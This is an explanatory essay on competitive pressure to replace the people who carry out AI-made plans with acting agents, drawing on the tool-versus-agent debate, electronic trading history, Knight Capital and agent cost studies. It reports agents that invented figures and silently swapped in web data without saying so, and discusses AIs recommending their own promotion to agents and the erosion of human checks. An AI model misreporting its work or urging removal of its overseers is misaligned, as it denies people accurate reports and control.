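# Competitive pressure to remove the people who carry out AI-made plans

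## What does it mean for an AI to plan and people to carry out the plan?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can write a plan without being able to carry it out. If a language model drafts a purchase order, for example, nothing is bought until a person or software connected to the model sends the order. An organisation that uses AI for planning must therefore decide whether people or software will carry out the steps. Its choice affects how fast it works and how much harm a bad plan can do before somebody stops it. Since at least 2011, some writers on AI safety have argued for leaving the steps to people. Their critics answer that firms and armies that do so will lose to rivals that do not, so the safer choice will not last.

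An *artifact* is an output that changes nothing until someone uses it, such as a plan, a design, a program or a set of instructions. A *human executor* is a person who carries out the steps of an AI-made plan. In an *artifact-only arrangement*, the AI produces only artifacts, and people perform every act that affects the world. An *acting agent* is an AI system that carries out steps itself through software tools, accounts, payments or machines. Older writing uses "tool AI" for a system that displays its best answer to a person and "agent AI" for a system that carries the answer out. None of these terms measures how capable a system is. A model in an artifact-only arrangement can become an acting agent once someone gives it the password to an account.

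Suppose the factory that makes a kitchenware chain's best-selling kettle goes bankrupt. The chain has two thousand of the kettles on order and has already sold several hundred of them online. It gives an AI its stock records, contracts and unfilled orders and asks for a plan. Within minutes the AI has drafted orders to two other manufacturers, proposed a higher price for the kettles still on the shelves, written an email to the waiting customers, and listed boxes to move from the northern warehouse to the southern one. So far nothing has changed outside the computer. In an artifact-only arrangement, a buyer places the orders, someone in the pricing team enters the new price, customer service sends the emails and warehouse workers load a lorry. An acting agent would place the orders through the manufacturers' websites, write the price into the shop's database and send the emails from the company's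 account. It could not move the boxes unless the warehouse had machines it could command, so many real cases will be mixtures of the two.

Programs are a difficult case among artifacts. If the AI writes a script that changes nine hundred prices and an employee runs it, the arrangement still formally counts as artifact-only. But the employee's only act is to run the script, and the software makes all the changes without the employee handling any individual price.

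### Executors and reviewers

A *reviewer* checks or approves what an AI does without performing the act. People easily confuse this role with the executor's, since both put a person between the AI and the world. Suppose the new kettle manufacturer asks for a deposit. In one company, a finance manager checks the deposit on a screen, finds it reasonable and presses "approve", and software transfers the money. The manager has reviewed the payment but has not made it, and the AI is an acting agent under supervision. In another company, the AI has no connection to the bank. A clerk copies the amount and account number from the AI's plan into the bank's website and sends the money without considering whether the deposit makes sense. The clerk has executed the payment, but nobody has reviewed it. Such a clerk is a *nominal executor*, someone who formally performs the act but only passes on what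 the AI has decided.

For some purposes, it does not matter whether a person carries out an AI's plan or can only veto it. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models a chatbot as a consultant whom a user can question before acting. The user keeps the power to make "or, equivalently, to veto" every action that affects anyone's payoff, and the paper applies the same model to an AI that acts directly, provided that the user can still block it. This is a reasonable model of who has the final say, but it leaves out time and labour. An order that needs a person to carry it out waits until that person acts, whereas an order subject only to a veto goes ahead unless somebody objects first. A manager can also approve five hundred payments with one click, while a clerk who has to type them needs days. A company can therefore save most of the wages by removing the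 clerk and keeping the manager, and still truthfully say that a person approves every payment.

Immorlica and colleagues imagine a system that screens résumés and rejects some candidates without human input. They suggest that one could still describe each rejection as the employer's own act, carried out through a sign-off policy the employer controls. But as such delegation spreads, they say, it may become more natural to model the AI as the one that acts.

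### The "tool" proposal of 2011–2012

The proposal to build AI that only displays its answers took shape in an exchange between Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AI far more intelligent than people. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a phone transcript followed by a month of emails, Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate the results of different actions shouldn't just report them. His model was Google Maps, which gives the user a route to a destination and lets them add constraints or ask for another route. He wrote that "Google Maps doesn't drive your car" unless someone manages to connect the car to it, which he thought neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person.

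Karnofsky also sketched the program. It starts from a fixed data set D and a fixed list of possible actions. It builds a scoring function U from the user's request. It then predicts an outcome, f(a, D), for each action a and keeps the action with the highest U(f(a, D)). Its last line reports that action and its predicted consequences. Tallinn replied that the prediction function worried him. He had argued earlier that even calculating an answer could have side effects, if a powerful enough system took over resources in the world to calculate better.

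Karnofsky set out the distinction between a tool and an agent publicly in 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well, while the agent executes the action. He argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can write a display command in place of an execution command, and he believed that nearly all modern software allowed this. Watson, the program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers aloud, but it could instead have listed its top candidates with a score for each.

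Holden Karnofsky was probably wrong that software in general waits for a person to act on its output. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, pointed to cars that adjust their own fuel mix, factory robots, and trading programs that execute orders within microseconds, all of which act without waiting for a person. He argued that people overestimate how common waiting is because they mostly notice the small part of software that does wait for them. He added that AI programmers were already more interested in self-driving cars than in "just" building Google Maps, which makes it harder to believe that nobody would be tempted to connect the mapping software to a car.

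Karnofsky's tool resembles an earlier idea, the oracle AI, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define in *Thinking inside the box* as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the term, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place. Karnofsky insisted that his tool was different. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was a system with aims of its own that people had confined, whereas his tool had no aims and so no reason to trick anyone. Both only give answers and leave people to carry out the steps, but they differ in how far a user can trust the answers.

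Karnofsky later became less confident in the tool approach. In 2016 he wrote, in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding behaviour that turns out well, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. It also seemed to him that modern methods made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its answers. He now saw a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible, though he did not rule it out. He had also suspected that the distinction between tools and agents explained why few AI experts shared the institute's worries, but *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) reports that he changed his view. These doubts concern how AI systems work internally, and people could still refuse any AI a bank account, however it was trained.

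### What human executors protect against

An AI that has no accounts, tools or machines cannot act directly, so people have to carry out its plans. The essayist Gwern Branwen rejects this arrangement in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* but describes it fairly. An AI might predict which chemical structures would make useful drugs, for instance, while doctors would still run the trials and decide what to give their patients. The AI's mistakes can hurt someone only if a person acts on them.

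People carry out plans slowly, which is useful when a plan is bad. If the AI misreads a stock record and drafts orders for twenty thousand kettles, the buyer may need an hour to place them, and the manufacturer has time to call and question them. Branwen cites Knight Capital as the opposite case. It was a high-frequency trading firm, and companies in that business cannot stay profitable with many people in the loop, so losses can mount before anyone finds the fault.

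Each executor can also refuse. Karnofsky's user can "discard" a route. The retailer's buyer may reject a proposed manufacturer because they remember it shipping faulty goods last winter, and a customer-service worker may refuse to send an email that misstates the reason for the delay. Neither needs authority over the whole plan to refuse their own part. How much protection this gives depends on the workplace, and it is lost if a manager tells the staff to work through the list without reading it.

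The remaining advantage concerns how people score the AI. In the model that Immorlica and colleagues build, a user and an AI exchange messages, and the user then chooses an action. The user's payoff depends on everyone's actions and on the state of the world, ω, minus the cost of the conversation. The AI's payoff is v(τ, ω), where τ is the transcript of the conversation. It doesn't depend on anyone's actions, so it is settled when the conversation ends. A human consultant may want the client's project to succeed because success looks good on a résumé, but the AI consultant has no such stake. The researchers offer this as a description of chatbots and make no safety claim for it, but a safety argument follows. The retailer's AI gains by misleading a manufacturer or frightening customers into accepting a substitute if the retailer scores it on next month's sales, but not if the retailer scores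 it on whether the quantities are right and the contracts correctly read.

Scoring the artifact has its own drawback, because it rewards advice that seems helpful when the user reads it. An AI scored this way may dwell on surprising merits or defects that are not representative. Immorlica and colleagues construct a numerical example in which everything the AI reports is accurate, yet a rational user gets no benefit from it. One possible fix they mention is to ask users for their verdict only after they have acted, but the score would then depend on events in the world again, which would remove some of the protection. Having people carry out the plan also doesn't guarantee that the AI is scored in the safer way, since a company can leave every step to its staff and still train the AI on sales figures.

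Better scoring would not remove some limits. People may carry out a plan that they do not understand. In Yudkowsky's example, they receive a DNA sequence that, according to the AI, will produce a protein that cures cancer, and they have to take this on faith because they cannot verify how the protein will fold. Branwen notes that even with simpler plans, users check less as their trust grows, and a summary may omit the one drawback they would have cared about. The ability to refuse also does not help when each step looks harmless. Over a year of sensible orders, emails and price changes, the retailer's AI could leave the company dependent on a single manufacturer without any buyer or clerk having a reason to refuse a step. This could happen without anyone intending it. Branwen points out that drivers who follow directions from Google Maps or Waze change the traffic itself, and routes that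 suit each driver can make a whole area worse to drive in. Having people carry out the plan also offers little protection against the person who asks for it. Karnofsky conceded in 2011 that his tool would be dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user. Yudkowsky had thought at length about what exactly people gain by routing plans through a human being, and he admitted that he had not got far.

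The arrangement is also easy to undo. Tallinn observed that a trivial "master" program can carry out an oracle's answers by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and then performing that action. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the AI may even recommend the change. The AI is one of its owner's most effective resources, so the best plan it can find may be one that puts it to work as an agent. Karnofsky himself allowed that, when a tool proposed to collect more data, people could begin to skip particular steps of review once it was clear that those steps worked as intended.

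Tallinn also asked whether competition would put groups running rival systems under enormous pressure to cut the time each system spent waiting for the next human interaction. Karnofsky agreed that it would, but thought this had little relevance because he expected the first reckless group to switch on such a system to win outright. In 2012 he took up the related objection that people would build agents to win a race for power. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Both replies concern a bid for world power and do not cover more ordinary cases, such as a retailer that connects its AI to the ordering system because a competitor did. Branwen had something closer to these cases in mind when he argued that agents would displace tools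 because they are worth more to their users and because acting also makes them more intelligent.

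## How much speed is lost when people carry out the steps?

Branwen argues that agents are worth more to their users largely because they save time. As an AI gets quicker at planning, the people who carry out its plans account for a growing share of the delay. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* he concludes that the gain from replacing those people grows as the AI improves, for both trading firms and drone fleets. Eventually it may justify replacing them with an AI that is worse in many respects but faster or cheaper. The kettle retailer might accept an agent that sometimes fails to haggle if it places the order before the manufacturer sells its spare stock to someone else. Branwen also thinks that users care more about results than advice, since someone who asks for directions wants to be at the destination. He therefore expects agents to win unless they are considerably worse, though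 he allows that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change.

### Amdahl's law

Branwen takes his arithmetic from computing. Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, s is the factor by which that part became faster, and S is the factor by which the whole process becomes faster. The rest of the process, which took the remaining 1 − p of the original time, takes as long as before, so S stays below 1/(1 − p) however large s becomes.

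In one of Branwen's examples, a person who oversees a trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, so p is 0.5 and even an instantaneous program could only double the speed. That person is a reviewer, but the formula applies to any slow step. Branwen also says that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by at most 10%. The exact figure is 1/0.9, or about 11%, but the error does not affect his argument.

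Suppose the retailer's AI takes 2 minutes to write a plan and the staff take 58 minutes to carry it out, including the time the plan waits for someone to pick it up. If the AI sees the results at once, the *cycle time*, which is the time from one plan to the next, including execution and observation of the result, is 60 minutes. Planning takes 2/60 of the cycle, so p is about 0.033. If the retailer buys a planner that is ten times faster, S = 1/(0.967 + 0.003), or 1.03, and the cycle shrinks by 3%, to 58.2 minutes. If the retailer instead keeps its old planner and lets an agent carry out the steps in 3 minutes, the cycle takes 5 minutes. An eight-hour day then has room for 96 cycles, compared with 8 when the staff do the work.

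When planning was slow, the retailer would have gained much less from having an agent carry out the steps. In the table, execution always takes 58 minutes for people and 3 minutes for an agent, and only the planning time varies.

| Planning time | Cycle with human executors | Cycle with an acting agent | Gain from removing the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 118 minutes | 63 minutes | 1.9 times |
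| 2 minutes | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 12 times |
| 12 seconds | 58.2 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 18 times |

These numbers illustrate Branwen's argument. The gain cannot exceed 58/3, or about 19, because the agent also needs time to act.

The example also makes human execution look slower than it has to be. Some of the 58 minutes is spent on the *handoff*, which means passing a step from the AI to a person or back, including any waiting and explaining. If the plan sits for 40 minutes in the inbox of a buyer who is in a meeting, the retailer could assign a buyer only to execute the AI's plans. Each cycle would then take 20 minutes, and 24 would fit in a day, with people still carrying out every step. The retailer could also hire more staff. Twelve teams working on unrelated plans would finish 96 a day, as many as the agent. But each plan would still take an hour to have any effect, and the retailer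 would have to pay twelve teams.

### Why the number of cycles matters

If the retailer needs only one plan, the agent saves it 55 minutes once. The saving matters much more when conditions keep changing, for example if a rival shop changes its kettle price every half hour. With a 60-minute cycle, the price that the retailer's staff enter at ten o'clock is based on data the AI had at nine, and it stays on the website until eleven. While the price is displayed, that data is between one and two hours old, or 90 minutes on average, and in 90 minutes the rival has typically changed its own price three times. With a 5-minute cycle, the average age is seven and a half minutes, and the retailer usually responds before the rival changes its price again.

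Each cycle also shows the AI how its last plan turned out. If a price cut attracts no orders, an agent can reverse it after five minutes, while the staff would leave it in place for an hour. The retailer can therefore try small changes at less risk and drop the bad ones.

But more cycles help only if each one provides new information. If four people an hour look at a kettle, there is almost nothing to learn from five minutes of data, and an agent that adjusted the price after every cycle would mostly be reacting to chance. If nothing relevant changes all day, the first plan remains good and the other 95 plans are wasted.

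### How electronic trading removed the people

Financial markets provide the fullest real case. Software there first calculated what people should trade, and later made the trades as well.

Thomas Peterffy, who later founded Interactive Brokers, began with something close to an artifact-only arrangement. By 1977 he could use a computer to work out what an option (such as the right to buy a share at a set price on a set date) should cost, but someone still had to stand in a trading pit and shout the order. *We Built A Robot That Types*, a radio profile (Kestenbaum, 2015), describes how he removed that step. In 1987 his engineers cut into the wiring of a terminal at Nasdaq, an exchange with no trading floor, and connected it to their own computer. A Nasdaq official told him that all orders had to come through the keyboard and gave him a week to comply. The engineers built a machine with rubber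 fingers that typed the orders. The rule did not bring back the human executor because it required a keyboard but not a human typist. In the 1990s, exchanges began to let traders connect their computers directly.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) kept people in the role for much longer. Its owners were floor brokers, floor traders and specialists (members who each ran the trading in particular stocks). According to *Transformation & Regulation*, a history of American share markets by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Historical Society, they welcomed technology as long as it did not threaten their position. From 1976 a computer system routed small orders automatically. In 1978 an electronic link began to carry orders between exchanges, but a teletype at the receiving exchange printed them for a specialist to execute. Bill Lupien, who had suggested the link, recalled that automatic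 execution would have been possible but the NYSE did not want it. In 1980 the NYSE's chairman defended its technology by saying that it respected human judgment in execution. The exchange spent more than $1 billion on screens, phones and hand-held terminals between 1982 and 1995, but the SEC economist Larry Harris said that in the early 1990s the specialists "still had to basically press the button".

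The NYSE was in effect like a retailer that buys a faster planner but keeps slower people to carry out the plans. The average trade on its floor took about two minutes in 1984 and 14 seconds in 2005, but by then its electronic rivals needed a second or less, according to the SEC Historical Society.

Regulation had protected the floor from some of this competition. Traders elsewhere had to respect a better price quoted on the NYSE, even though a person had to honour it by hand. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, which ended this protection for manual quotations. The Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Wins Approval for Wider Use of Automated Trading Systems* explained in 2006 that the regulation required traders to respect the best price only if they could get it on a fast, automated market. They could ignore a market that took more than a second to respond.

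In October 2006 the NYSE began offering fully automated access to its displayed quotations. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) reports that the average time the NYSE took to execute a small order that could trade at once fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over the same period, the exchange's share of trading in its listed stocks fell from 79.1% to 25.1%. In October 2008 it replaced its specialists with "designated market makers", a change that the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* calls semantic but symbolic.

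These numbers do not isolate the effect of speed. The NYSE lost much of its market share while it was automating, so slow execution cannot explain the whole fall. Scandals over the specialists and the chief executive's pay had also weakened the people who defended the floor. Catherine Kinney, the exchange's president in the mid-2000s, stressed volume. By her account in the SEC Historical Society's history, officials knew even before the new rules that the specialists could never handle as many trades as the exchange needed to compete. Still, people went on executing trades for thirty years after orders began to arrive electronically. The exchange's owners wanted to keep them, and for part of that time a rule made traders elsewhere respect their prices.

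Futures exchanges, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price, also changed at an uneven pace. In 1998 The Independent reported that the share of trading in German government bond futures held by London's futures exchange, which still used shouted orders, had dropped from 70% the previous summer to 19%. An electronic exchange in Germany had taken the rest. London still dominated the more complex contracts on short-term interest rates, and a spokesperson said this was because of the shouting, since existing electronic systems suited the simpler bond contract. When CME Group (2015), which runs exchanges in Chicago and New York, announced that it would close most of its futures pits, shouted orders made up only 1% of its futures volume. It kept most of its options pits open because, according to Finextra's *CME turns down the volume on open outcry trading*,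 options remained harder to trade on a screen. A year later CME Group said that it would close the New York floor too, after the volume of the options still trading there had fallen by a further 53%.

### Racing after the people have gone

Competition over speed continued after software began making the trades. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied moments when the prices of two closely related investments drift apart. One pair was a futures contract and a fund that both track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If the futures contract rises, the fund should rise too, but it lags for a few milliseconds. A program that detects the gap can profit by selling the more expensive investment and buying the cheaper one. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, a regional bank in the US central banking system, the median duration of such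 a gap fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit from exploiting it stayed constant.

A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds just to react to a flash on a screen. Human traders were therefore already too slow to compete before 2005, and the fall from 97 to 7 milliseconds came from machines overtaking other machines. Traders kept trying to get faster because the total profit stayed constant and the fastest trader took it. A firm gains little by halving its delay if its rival does the same.

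Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) later measured this race in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. They used messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data leave out. Without the failed attempts, a researcher can see who won a race but not that anyone else competed. The data covered FTSE 350 stocks over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, about 2.2 billion messages in all, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. For each stock in the FTSE 100, the largest companies in that group, Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume.

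Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. An average race was worth about half the smallest possible price move, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that together the races act like a tax of 0.5 basis points on trading, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. They calculate that market designs that ended the races would cut investors' trading costs, measured as the market's cost of liquidity, by 17%. About $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide, though this is a rough estimate because it extends London data from one autumn to the whole world.

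Peterffy told Kestenbaum that automation had made trading much cheaper for everyone, but that shaving another three milliseconds off an order has "absolutely no social value". The first minutes and seconds that software saved probably helped customers, but the later milliseconds mainly determined which firm got the profit. Budish and colleagues propose ending the race for speed by replacing continuous trading with auctions at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second.

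### Knight Capital

Fast execution also speeds up mistakes. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a fault in the software that sent customers' orders to the market. The software split each order into smaller ones and sent these until it had filled the original. Knight's servers still held an old, unused function for doing this, and in 2005 Knight had moved the part of it that counted the shares already bought or sold. In July 2012 a technician missed one of the eight servers when installing new code, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work.

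When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server triggered the old function. The function no longer had a working count, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. A clerk typing one order every ten seconds would have entered 270 in that time and would probably have questioned the repeated orders.

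Knight had people watching. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees saw an unusual position building up as soon as trading began. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, fell behind when volume was high, and did not show the firm's limits, so viewers had to know them by heart. The technology team then tried to fix the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which set off the old function on those servers as well.

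The details only partly support Branwen, who attributes the loss to the shortage of people in the loop. Forty-five minutes is ample time for a person to disconnect a computer. Knight's staff ran out of time because they were looking for the cause, and nobody had told them when to cut the connection. The SEC wrote that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode, and it faulted Knight for having no automatic control that stopped orders once the firm passed a set limit. It did not suggest that people go back to entering the orders. Checks and limits like these slow a fast firm very little. But somebody has to foresee the type of failure and install the control beforehand, whereas a person who carries out the steps slowly limits the damage even from faults nobody foresaw.

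### Where speed is worth little

In many tasks, most of the time goes to waiting for something that neither the AI nor its executors can speed up. If the new manufacturer needs six weeks to make and ship the kettles, an agent that places the order 55 minutes sooner shortens the customers' wait by less than a tenth of one per cent. In Amdahl's formula, the six weeks belong to 1 − p, the part that stays the same. A biologist whose cells need two weeks to grow gains almost nothing if an agent starts the next experiment in five minutes when a technician would take an hour. Builders have to let concrete harden before they can load it, and a lawyer who files a document an hour early still has to wait for the court's hearing date. In work like this, an employer can keep human executors and lose almost no time.

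The delays can still add up if a slow process has many handoffs. Cells that are ready at two in the morning wait seven hours for a technician who arrives at nine. If that happens at ten steps of an experiment, the laboratory loses nearly three days.

Speed also regains its value when people have to queue for something scarce. Suppose the new manufacturer has one free production slot this month and a rival chain wants it too. The chain whose order arrives first gets its kettles in six weeks and the other waits for the next slot, so ordering 55 minutes later could delay a chain's kettles by a month.

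## What do human executors cost in money, coordination and errors?

Having people carry out an AI's plans may be expensive for a company even if it causes almost no delay. The company has to pay them, somebody has to explain the plan to them, and they make mistakes of their own. They also catch mistakes, which is the main reason to think they may be worth the money.

### Wages and computing bills

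*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people and AI agents on 16 computer tasks, such as matching invoices, writing a job description and designing a logo. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, hired three experienced freelancers for each task and let them use any software, including AI. Four agents attempted the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Programs scored the work.

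On tasks that both the agents and the people completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, so a job that takes a person an hour would take an agent about seven minutes. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 a task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude.

The agents also did much worse work. People scored 84.6% on average, while the four agents scored between 34.5% and 53.0%. Wang and colleagues report that the agents' success rates were "32.5–49.5% lower". That range is in percentage points, since it roughly matches the differences between the scores. Relative to the people's score, the agents scored 37% to 59% lower. The programs gave partial credit at several checkpoints in each task, so the scores are not simple pass rates. With pass-or-fail scoring, OpenHands with Claude could not have scored 91.7% on two writing tasks that it attempted once each.

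Some of the failures were hard to see. One agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet but could not read the images. It made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another had trouble extracting numbers from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for replacements. A manager would know something had gone wrong on receiving half a spreadsheet, but may well act on a complete one with invented figures.

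The study compares whole tasks, so it does not show what execution alone costs. Each freelancer and each agent had to work out how to do the job as well as do it. Nobody carried out an AI-written plan, and most of the tasks produced an artifact (a document, a spreadsheet or a design). A clerk with a finished plan should need less time than a freelancer who starts from nothing, but the clerk's employer also has to pay for explaining the plan.

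The freelancers who chose to use AI come a little closer to the artifact-only arrangement. Those who used it for a single step, such as suggesting logo ideas, worked 24.3% faster than freelancers who used no AI. Those who relied on it for the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because of the time they spent checking and correcting its output. The slowdown is weak evidence because, by the study's percentages, only about three of the 48 freelancers worked this way, and Wang and colleagues suspect that less expert freelancers were more likely to do so.

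In one case, the Manus agent failed a data-analysis task because it could not navigate the file store. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than it took a person alone. An employer can therefore give an agent most of a job even if the agent cannot do one of the steps.

The agents' scores are probably the most outdated part of the study. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, and agents have improved quickly since then. There is no reason to expect freelancers' rates to change as fast.

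### When is a cheaper agent worth its mistakes?

Suppose a person does a job at cost c_H and fails with probability f_H, while an agent does it at cost c_A and fails with probability f_A. If each failure costs the firm L, the expected cost of using the person is c_H + f_H × L, and that of using the agent is c_A + f_A × L. When the agent fails more often, it is still the cheaper choice as long as

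L < (c_H − c_A) / (f_A − f_H)

In words, a firm gains by switching when the loss per failure is below the saving divided by the agent's extra failure rate.

Using OpenHands on Claude saves $22.40 a task ($24.79 − $2.39). If the agent fails on 40 more tasks per hundred than a person does, the firm saves money only when a failure costs less than $56. If a better agent fails on just four more tasks per hundred, that limit rises to $560. If the agent fails no more often than a person, the firm saves money no matter how much a failure costs.

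The kettle retailer would therefore switch to agents gradually. An email with the wrong delivery date might cost it a $10 voucher, so it could let even a poor agent send the emails. A mistyped price that sells a few dozen kettles below cost might lose $200, so the retailer should keep a person on that job until the agent makes no more than about 11 extra failures per hundred tasks. If an order to the wrong factory would lose $20,000, the agent should replace the buyer only once it makes no more than about one extra failure per 900 orders. As agents improve, they take over tasks with costlier failures, and people keep the ones where a failure does the most damage.

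Agents also come closer to matching people in some kinds of work than in others. The table applies the rule to OpenHands with Claude. Its dollar figures are rough because it treats Wang and colleagues' scores as success rates and assumes the same $22.40 saving for every skill.

| Skill | People's score | Agent's score | Switching pays if a failure costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 91.7% | 41.7% | $45 |
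| Data analysis | 82.3% | 40.6% | $54 |
| Computation and administration | 71.5% | 42.0% | $76 |
| Design | 91.7% | 62.5% | $77 |
| Writing | 94.4% | 91.7% | $830 |

The last row is based on only two tasks, a job description and a quarterly report, which both follow a set format. But it illustrates how sharply the limit rises once an agent comes close to a person's standard.

The rule assumes that a failure costs the same whoever causes it. If the person fails 15% of the time and the agent 19%, the limit on L is $560 when their failures cost the same. If the agent's failures cost twice as much as the person's, the firm gains only when 0.19 × 2L − 0.15 × L is less than $22.40, and the limit drops to about $97. Agents' failures could easily cost more. Nobody may notice the invented bill figures for weeks, and a fast agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone stops it, as Knight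 Capital's software did. The law also affects L because it decides who pays for an agent's errors, and a firm will tend to leave out any loss that falls on somebody else.

Other changes favour the agent. If placing an order an hour sooner is worth $100 to the retailer, the saving grows by that amount, and the limit at an extra failure rate of 0.40 rises from $56 to $306. If the retailer instead adds a reviewer who costs $5 a task and catches half of the extra failures, the saving falls to $17.40, but the extra failure rate falls to 0.20, so the limit rises from $56 to $87. A firm may therefore find it profitable to dismiss its executors sooner if it keeps a reviewer.

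### Explaining the plan

Suppose the retailer's AI plans to raise the price of the remaining kettles once the new manufacturer confirms the order. If the AI has access to the shop's database, it needs one command with a product code and the new price. If an employee makes the change, the AI has to explain which screen to open, whether the increase applies to the red kettles as well as the steel ones, and what to do if the confirmation never comes.

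AI systems do not naturally plan in a form that suits office workers. Wang and colleagues found that agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even slides and logos, while people used menus and a mouse. The agents' detailed steps matched 34.9% of people's steps when the people were also programming, but only 7.1% when they weren't. An AI that plans in its own way would have to translate much of the plan before most employees could follow it. The agents also often failed when converting their work from program-friendly formats into the Word and PowerPoint files that people prefer.

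Context also gets lost when a person carries out the plan. The AI may have read every contract and stock record, but the buyer gets a page of instructions. If the manufacturer offers 480 kettles today or 500 next week, the buyer does not know whether the missing 20 matter. They can guess, or ask the AI and wait for a revised plan. They also have to report what they did, or the next plan will count 20 kettles that were never bought. An agent that places the order itself can have the contracts, the offer and the result in one place, though it can still misread them.

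Freelancers in the study who worked on long tasks also repeatedly reread their instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that they couldn't remember every detail, or that they wanted to be sure what the next step meant before starting it. Rereading takes time, but it probably prevents some errors, since several of the agents' wrong calculations came from false assumptions about what the instructions asked for.

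An office that works nine to five on weekdays is open for 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Plans that arrive at random times wait an average of about 15 hours for it to open, before they join anybody's queue. The retailer could keep someone on duty at all times, but filling one post would take at least 4.2 full-time employees, whereas an agent costs the same at night as during the day.

An executor may also understand the plan perfectly well and think it is wrong. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) is a theoretical model of a company in which an AI, or a person, sets the strategy and human managers make the decisions that follow from it. In the model, the revenue from decision k is

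R_k = α_k × 1(d_k = T_k) + Σ γ_kl × 1(d_k fits d_l)

Here d_k is the manager's choice and T_k is the best choice for that decision considered alone. 1(…) equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The company therefore earns α_k when the decision is right in itself, and γ_kl for each other decision it fits. Managers can disagree with the strategist about the right choice even when both have the same information.

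Suppose the AI decides to replace the old kettle with an expensive one and to charge more for it. The pricing manager thinks customers won't pay more and keeps the old price. If getting the price right is worth $1,000 by itself and matching it to the kettle is worth $3,000, the manager costs the company $2,000 by acting alone, even if they are right about the price. They should have objected before the buyer ordered the kettles.

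A strategist can get a plan carried out by persuading people or by controlling their decisions. In Gans's model, control is worth most where disagreement makes persuasion least effective. He assumes that an AI will be more credible where there is plenty of data and less credible where a decision calls for judgment, so the AI needs little formal authority in the work it does best. An AI that carries out the plan itself has more control than any manager could, since no human executor is left to disagree. If the model is right, a company would gain the most coordination by removing people from work that calls for judgment, where their objections may be most worth hearing. Gans calls the paper a thought experiment, and he has no data from companies that tried this.

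### Following an AI's advice in the laboratory

Willing people can also fail to turn advice into results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked alone on a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use leading AI models of mid-2025. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

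People using AI did not clearly do better in the trial, even though models of this kind had beaten experts on written tests of biological knowledge. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

Part of the gap came from the models' advice, which was frequently wrong on one task. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues also point to the difficulty of getting accurate, specific answers from a model, which depends partly on knowing what to ask. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to hold and move things better than text does. By the last week, AI users found the AI less helpful than they had in the second week,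 while people without AI had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

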